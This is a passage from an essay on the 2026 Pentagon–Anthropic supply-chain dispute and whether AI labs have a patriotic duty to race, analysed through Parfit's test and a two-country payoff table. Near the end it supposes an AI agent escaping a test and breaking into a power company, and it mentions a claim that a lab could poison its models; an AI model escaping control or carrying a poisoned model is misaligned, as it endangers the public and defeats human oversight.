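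Contractors bear some of the remaining costs. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the section 4713 order as an active requirement. Mondaq says they do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. However, the Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its activities involving Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create these risks.

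Technology trade groups supported Anthropic in court, even though many of their members compete with it or sell to the Pentagon. They feared that the government could treat their members the same way without warning. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA complained that the September ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

The government kept using Anthropic's newest technology during the dispute. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept its access to Mythos. Lin cited reports from April that NASA was also using Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

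The NSA's use of Mythos does not fit the claim that Anthropic might poison its own models, because an agency that protects military networks would be one of the best places for a hostile company to plant a poisoned model. The government could reply that the NSA can check whether a software flaw Mythos reports is real, whereas a soldier may have no time to check a targeting system. That difference would justify keeping Claude out of weapons, but it does not resolve the inconsistency.

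In June 2026 the government also imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Such controls can restrict sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the country as well as selling it abroad, so they can hurt a lab with many foreign customers and employees more than losing one military contract would. Governments normally restrict exports of things they consider too valuable or dangerous for rivals to have, so the controls suggest that the government considers the models very capable.

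The controls would be a punishment if they exempted equally capable models from other labs, or if officials offered to lift them if Anthropic changed its contract terms. A rule that covered every model above a certain level of cyber skill would be ordinary security policy, even if Anthropic's models were the first to reach that level. Neither court ruled on the controls.

### Declining, buying elsewhere and punishing

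Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that a firm may decline a sale. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, but grants that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He argues that a supplier should not take on critical military work and then keep control over lawful uses of its product. This is a fair objection to a supplier that adds conditions later, but Anthropic's two limits were in its policy for the Pentagon from the start, and the Pentagon asked to change the terms.

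The two sides also agreed that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. When Lin blocked the penalties in March, she said explicitly that the department did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers. If Hegseth had let the contract end, Anthropic would have had very little to sue over, and he could still have chosen OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Purchasing decisions are hard to distinguish from punishments because a government can present almost any penalty as a choice about what to buy. One test is whether a measure protects something the government is buying.

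| Measure | What it does | Legal position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops using Claude | Buys elsewhere | Lawful, and Anthropic offered to help |
| Contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work | Buys elsewhere where Claude could affect the product, but otherwise looks more like punishment | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and a request for rehearing is pending |
| No federal agency may use Claude | Mostly punishes, since many of the agencies do no security work | Lin found it unlawful |
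| Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | Punishes | Lin found it unlawful |
| The Defense Production Act | Compels a sale | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |
| Export controls on two models | Protects or punishes, depending on how rivals fare | Neither court considered them |

Restricting contractors is the hardest case. An army that does not trust a model for targeting has good reason to keep it out of the missiles it buys from contractors. It has less reason to stop an accountant at the missile company from using the model to check an invoice, even one for Pentagon work. An order limited to software that ends up in military systems would have met the Pentagon's practical concern with less burden on everyone.

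Punishing one company can also frighten others. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. It is hard to tell whether this frightened other companies. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms about eight weeks later, but it also had commercial reasons to do so.

If labs become afraid to refuse, the country also loses, because the Pentagon needs suppliers to tell it when a model is not ready for a task. A supplier that expects to be banned for saying so may keep quiet. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials made a broader argument in October, when they urged the full court to rehear the case. Supporters of rehearing claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Trump had said that the same position put American lives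 at risk.

Both courts ruled on what Hegseth could do to a supplier and left open whether Claude should ever choose a target or watch Americans. Congress could settle that question by writing the two limits into law or by rejecting them. Until it does, which limits apply will depend partly on which supplier the Pentagon chooses.

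## What happens when every country's labs reason this way

Hegseth wanted to move American forces to "a better and more patriotic service" than Anthropic's. A minister in Beijing could ask DeepSeek for the same patriotism, and one in Paris could ask Mistral, the leading French lab. The race argument's fifth premise is that labs ought to scale fast because doing so serves their country. If that is a duty, Chinese and French engineers have it too. The argument's American supporters seldom say whether they want those engineers to act on it.

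### Parfit's test for a shared duty

The British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a test for duties like this one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his account, a moral theory gives each person aims, such as that their own children do well. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if everyone's aims turn out worse when everyone successfully follows it than when no one does. The harm has to come from following the theory, not from trying and failing to follow it.

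*Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (Adams, 1989) discusses Parfit's example of poor fishermen whose waters are running out of fish. A fisherman who doesn't limit his catch feeds his own children slightly better, whatever the others do. But if nobody limits his catch, all the children end up much hungrier than if everyone limited his. Parfit thought ordinary morality runs into this problem because it tells people to give some priority to those close to them, including their children, clients and "fellow citizens".

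Pure self-interest can lead to the same result, but Parfit did not count this against it as a theory, because it is meant to guide one person at a time. Adams compares it to a coach, who doesn't promise that a plan will work if the other team uses it too. Parfit thought morality was different because it is a code for everyone. So the test doesn't apply to a lab that scales fast only because doing so is profitable. But a lab that calls speed its duty is claiming that any lab in its position should do the same, so it has to consider what would happen if they all did.

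### Two labs in rival states

Suppose lab A is American, lab B is Chinese, and each cares only about its own country's safety. If only one lab accelerates, its country gains a lead that raises its own safety by 3 points and lowers the other country's by 3. If both accelerate, neither country gains a lead. Each lab that accelerates also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both countries, which lowers each country's safety by 1 point.

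| | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | America 0, China 0 | America −4, China +2 |
| A accelerates | America +2, China −4 | America −2, China −2 |

Lab A makes America 2 points safer by accelerating, whatever Lab B does, and Lab B can do the same for China. So both accelerate, and each country ends up 2 points worse off than if both labs had held back.

The numbers illustrate a general condition. If the lead is worth *L* to a country and each accelerating lab adds danger *d* to both countries, accelerating is worth *L* − *d* to a lab's own country whatever the rival does, but if both labs accelerate, each country loses 2*d*. The duty is therefore self-defeating whenever *d* is between zero and *L*. If *d* is larger than *L*, a patriotic lab should hold back even when its rival doesn't. If faster AI does both countries more good than harm wherever it is built, *d*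 is negative and everyone gains when every lab accelerates. Andreessen is optimistic enough about AI to hold that view, though his slogan "We win, they lose" suggests that he wouldn't recommend the duty to Chinese labs.

The outcome also changes if a country fears falling behind much more than it values being ahead. If the leader gained only half a point but the follower still lost 3, each lab would do best to hold back as long as the other did. This is the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman described, and two labs that cared only about defence might well face it.

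Adams, who disagreed with much of Parfit's argument, objected that a theory fails the test only when everybody ends up worse off, which he thought was rare. Suppose America would get its lead even if both labs accelerated. It would gain 3 points from the lead, lose 2 to the danger, and end up a point better off than if both had held back. Racing would be bad for China, and perhaps for the world, but it would not defeat America's own aim. America has much more computing power than China, so its officials may believe they are in this situation.

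Adams also doubted that it matters what would happen if everyone followed a theory perfectly, since people never will. This is a fair objection about morality in general, but it is weaker for AI labs, because there are only a few of them and several governments are already asking them for loyalty.

His other objection is that some duties are about how a person acts, whatever the result. A doctor may owe the patient in front of her the best care even if this leaves her without money for equipment that would help later patients more. A founder could see serving the country as this kind of duty, like keeping a promise. But the race argument can't use this defence, because it justifies speed only by its result, a safer country.

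Parfit proposed a modest revision to ordinary morality, under which people should stop favouring their own when enough others will do the same and everyone's people would be better off as a result. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik replied that ordinary morality already requires this, since the fishermen clearly ought to try to agree on a limit, and Parfit accepted the point. On either view, a lab that wants to serve its country should support a reliable agreement to slow down if one is available, but it has no duty to slow down alone.

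### What China asks of its labs

Chinese law is much clearer about helping the state than about building AI quickly. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, but a company would have little chance of enforcing this. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, states that private businesses should support the Communist Party's leadership and take an active part in building a modern socialist power, but neither law sets a pace for training AI models.

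American law also gives the government compulsory powers, including the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The United States and China differ more in practice than in law. Anthropic publicly refused its government, sued it, and won one of its two cases. No Chinese lab is known to have done anything similar.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won many of them, but most of the organisations that won repeatedly were companies that reported no state ownership. So fusion seems to work partly through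 ordinary purchasing, much as the Pentagon's dealings with Silicon Valley do. These companies were willing to sell, but we can't tell from the contracts whether they felt free to refuse.

Xi has also appealed to entrepreneurs directly. In 2020 he told them that a company's business may have no borders but that they have a motherland. In February 2025, five months before Trump's speech on loyalty, he met a group that included Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Jack Ma of Alibaba. He asked them to be ambitious to serve the country, to obey the law, and to help others prosper once they were rich. Like Trump, he combined the appeal with promises of better conditions for business. His listeners had more reason to be careful than Trump's, because regulators had halted the share sale of Ma's company Ant in 2020, shortly after Ma criticised them.

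Chinese labs mostly describe their aims much as American labs do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI, and that China could not remain a follower forever and should start contributing to the technology it had long used. That national pride led him to publish his models, which American companies can also use. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal. American officials are more suspicious of the labs. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Z.ai in January 2025, saying it had helped modernise the Chinese military, which the company denied. An unnamed official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but the government did not publish its evidence. The labs' own statements are not much more reliable, because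 a Chinese company has reasons to sound patriotic at home and harmless abroad.

Serving the state has sometimes slowed Chinese labs. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, which delayed the model. Chinese leaders want their labs to move fast and to be independent of America, and for now these aims conflict.

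Many Chinese commentators still reason much as American hawks do, in that both treat the other side's precautions as a reason to try harder. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, these commentators thought Washington had called for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency.

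### Mistral and European independence

France can requisition goods and services when the nation faces a serious threat, but no French law gives a lab a general duty to work for the army. Mistral does military work by choice. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop AI for military systems. In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

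Mistral presents itself as the supplier that keeps Europe independent. President Emmanuel Macron supported this in February 2025 by urging people to download Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. The claim is partly true. Mistral's largest shareholder since September 2025 has been ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, and a customer that runs an open Mistral model on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to relations between France and the United States. But Mistral trains its models on Nvidia's chips, and its early investors include Andreessen's venture capital firm. So Mistral can better protect Europe from losing access to a model than from losing access to chips.

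Mistral's kind of patriotism does better on Parfit's test than racing does, because two countries can both be independent but can't both be ahead. If every large country had a lab that could keep its hospitals and army running in a dispute, most of them would be safer, but they would pay for a lot of duplicated work and often get worse models than they could have bought. Mistral has also shown less interest than its American rivals in reaching superintelligence first, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has compared talk of AGI to religion.

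### A duty only for democracies

Supporters of the race argument can reply that a lab has a duty to help its country win only if the country is a democracy, because an American lead and a Chinese lead would have very different consequences. Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner all give versions of this reason.

This reply gets around Parfit's test, because if everyone followed the restricted duty, American labs would accelerate, Chinese labs would hold back, and there would be no race. The regimes also differ. China has no competitive national elections, its courts answer to the Communist Party, and it imprisons people for criticising the leadership.

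Under the restricted duty, Chinese labs would have to make their own country less safe, and hardly anyone expects them to. Their government also doesn't accept the description. In a 2021 white paper, it called China's system a "whole-process people's democracy". If each state decides for itself whether it qualifies, every state will say it does, and every lab will race. An American who rejects China's claim may be entirely right, but that won't change what the Chinese government does, so the restricted duty could be correct and still leave both countries at −2.

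Democracies can also become less democratic. Hungary was a democracy when it joined the European Union in 2004, but in 2022 the European Parliament declared it an "electoral autocracy". A lab that builds a decisive military system for an elected president is also building it for whoever holds the office next. The lab could promise to stop supplying a government that defied the courts or cancelled an election, but this would help little if the government already had a copy of the model's weights. Before handing anything over, the labs would have to agree on the conditions for ending supply and on who decides whether they have been met.

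By MacIntyre's reasoning, a duty that depends on democracy is also not really patriotic, because it is owed to an ideal rather than a country. A French lab with this duty would have to help whichever democracy was best placed to lead, even if that meant helping OpenAI and hurting Mistral.

### Loyalty to humanity, to allies or to no country

OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

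Parfit's problem arises only when a theory gives different people different aims. Labs that all served humanity would share one aim, so one lab's success could not defeat another's aim. But each lab could still believe that its own victory would be best for humanity. Under the charter, OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful and well-meaning enough to deserve help, and it has not announced that any rival is. Loyalty to humanity can therefore produce much the same race as loyalty to a country.

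Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the same equipment. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He hoped its adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to compete. By September 2026 he still wanted to restrict China's access to chips but no longer wanted to scale quickly.

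A coalition reduces the number of competitors, and its members could agree on common limits to how fast they develop AI. It also lets outsiders join, which a purely American lead does not. But the coalition and China would still face the two-lab problem, because China's leaders would probably see an offer to join as a demand to give up their system. Allies also have to trust whoever leads the coalition, and Mistral's popularity with the French state suggests that this trust is limited.

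A lab could also try to be loyal to no country. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed that technology companies become a neutral "digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and helps no government attack anyone. If every lab did this, they would still have commercial reasons to race, but not national ones. A frontier lab would find it very hard to stay neutral, because it needs chips, electricity and permits from some state and must obey that state's export laws. Microsoft itself has agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

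### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most direct way out of the two-lab problem is an agreement between the governments. American and Chinese teams had already discussed AI before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, the two presidents agreed on two things concerning AI, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists:

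- a regular dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November;
- a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though it is not specifically about AI. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

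Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington wanted the dialogue to cover safety practices, and that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November or the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November took its place.

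The accounts of that meeting differ. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. The two sides may well have agreed on it in conversation, but for now Bessent is the only public source for it.

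The understanding would go further than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is much vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, a single approval could cover hundreds of strikes, which would not be much of a check. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

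The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, a quick message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack. Shared testing methods could also make accidents less likely in both countries, which would lower *d*.

But the two sides have not agreed to any limit on how fast a lab may scale. Bessent said American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Under Parfit's revised duty, people must hold back only if enough others will do the same, and neither government has yet given the other a way to check.
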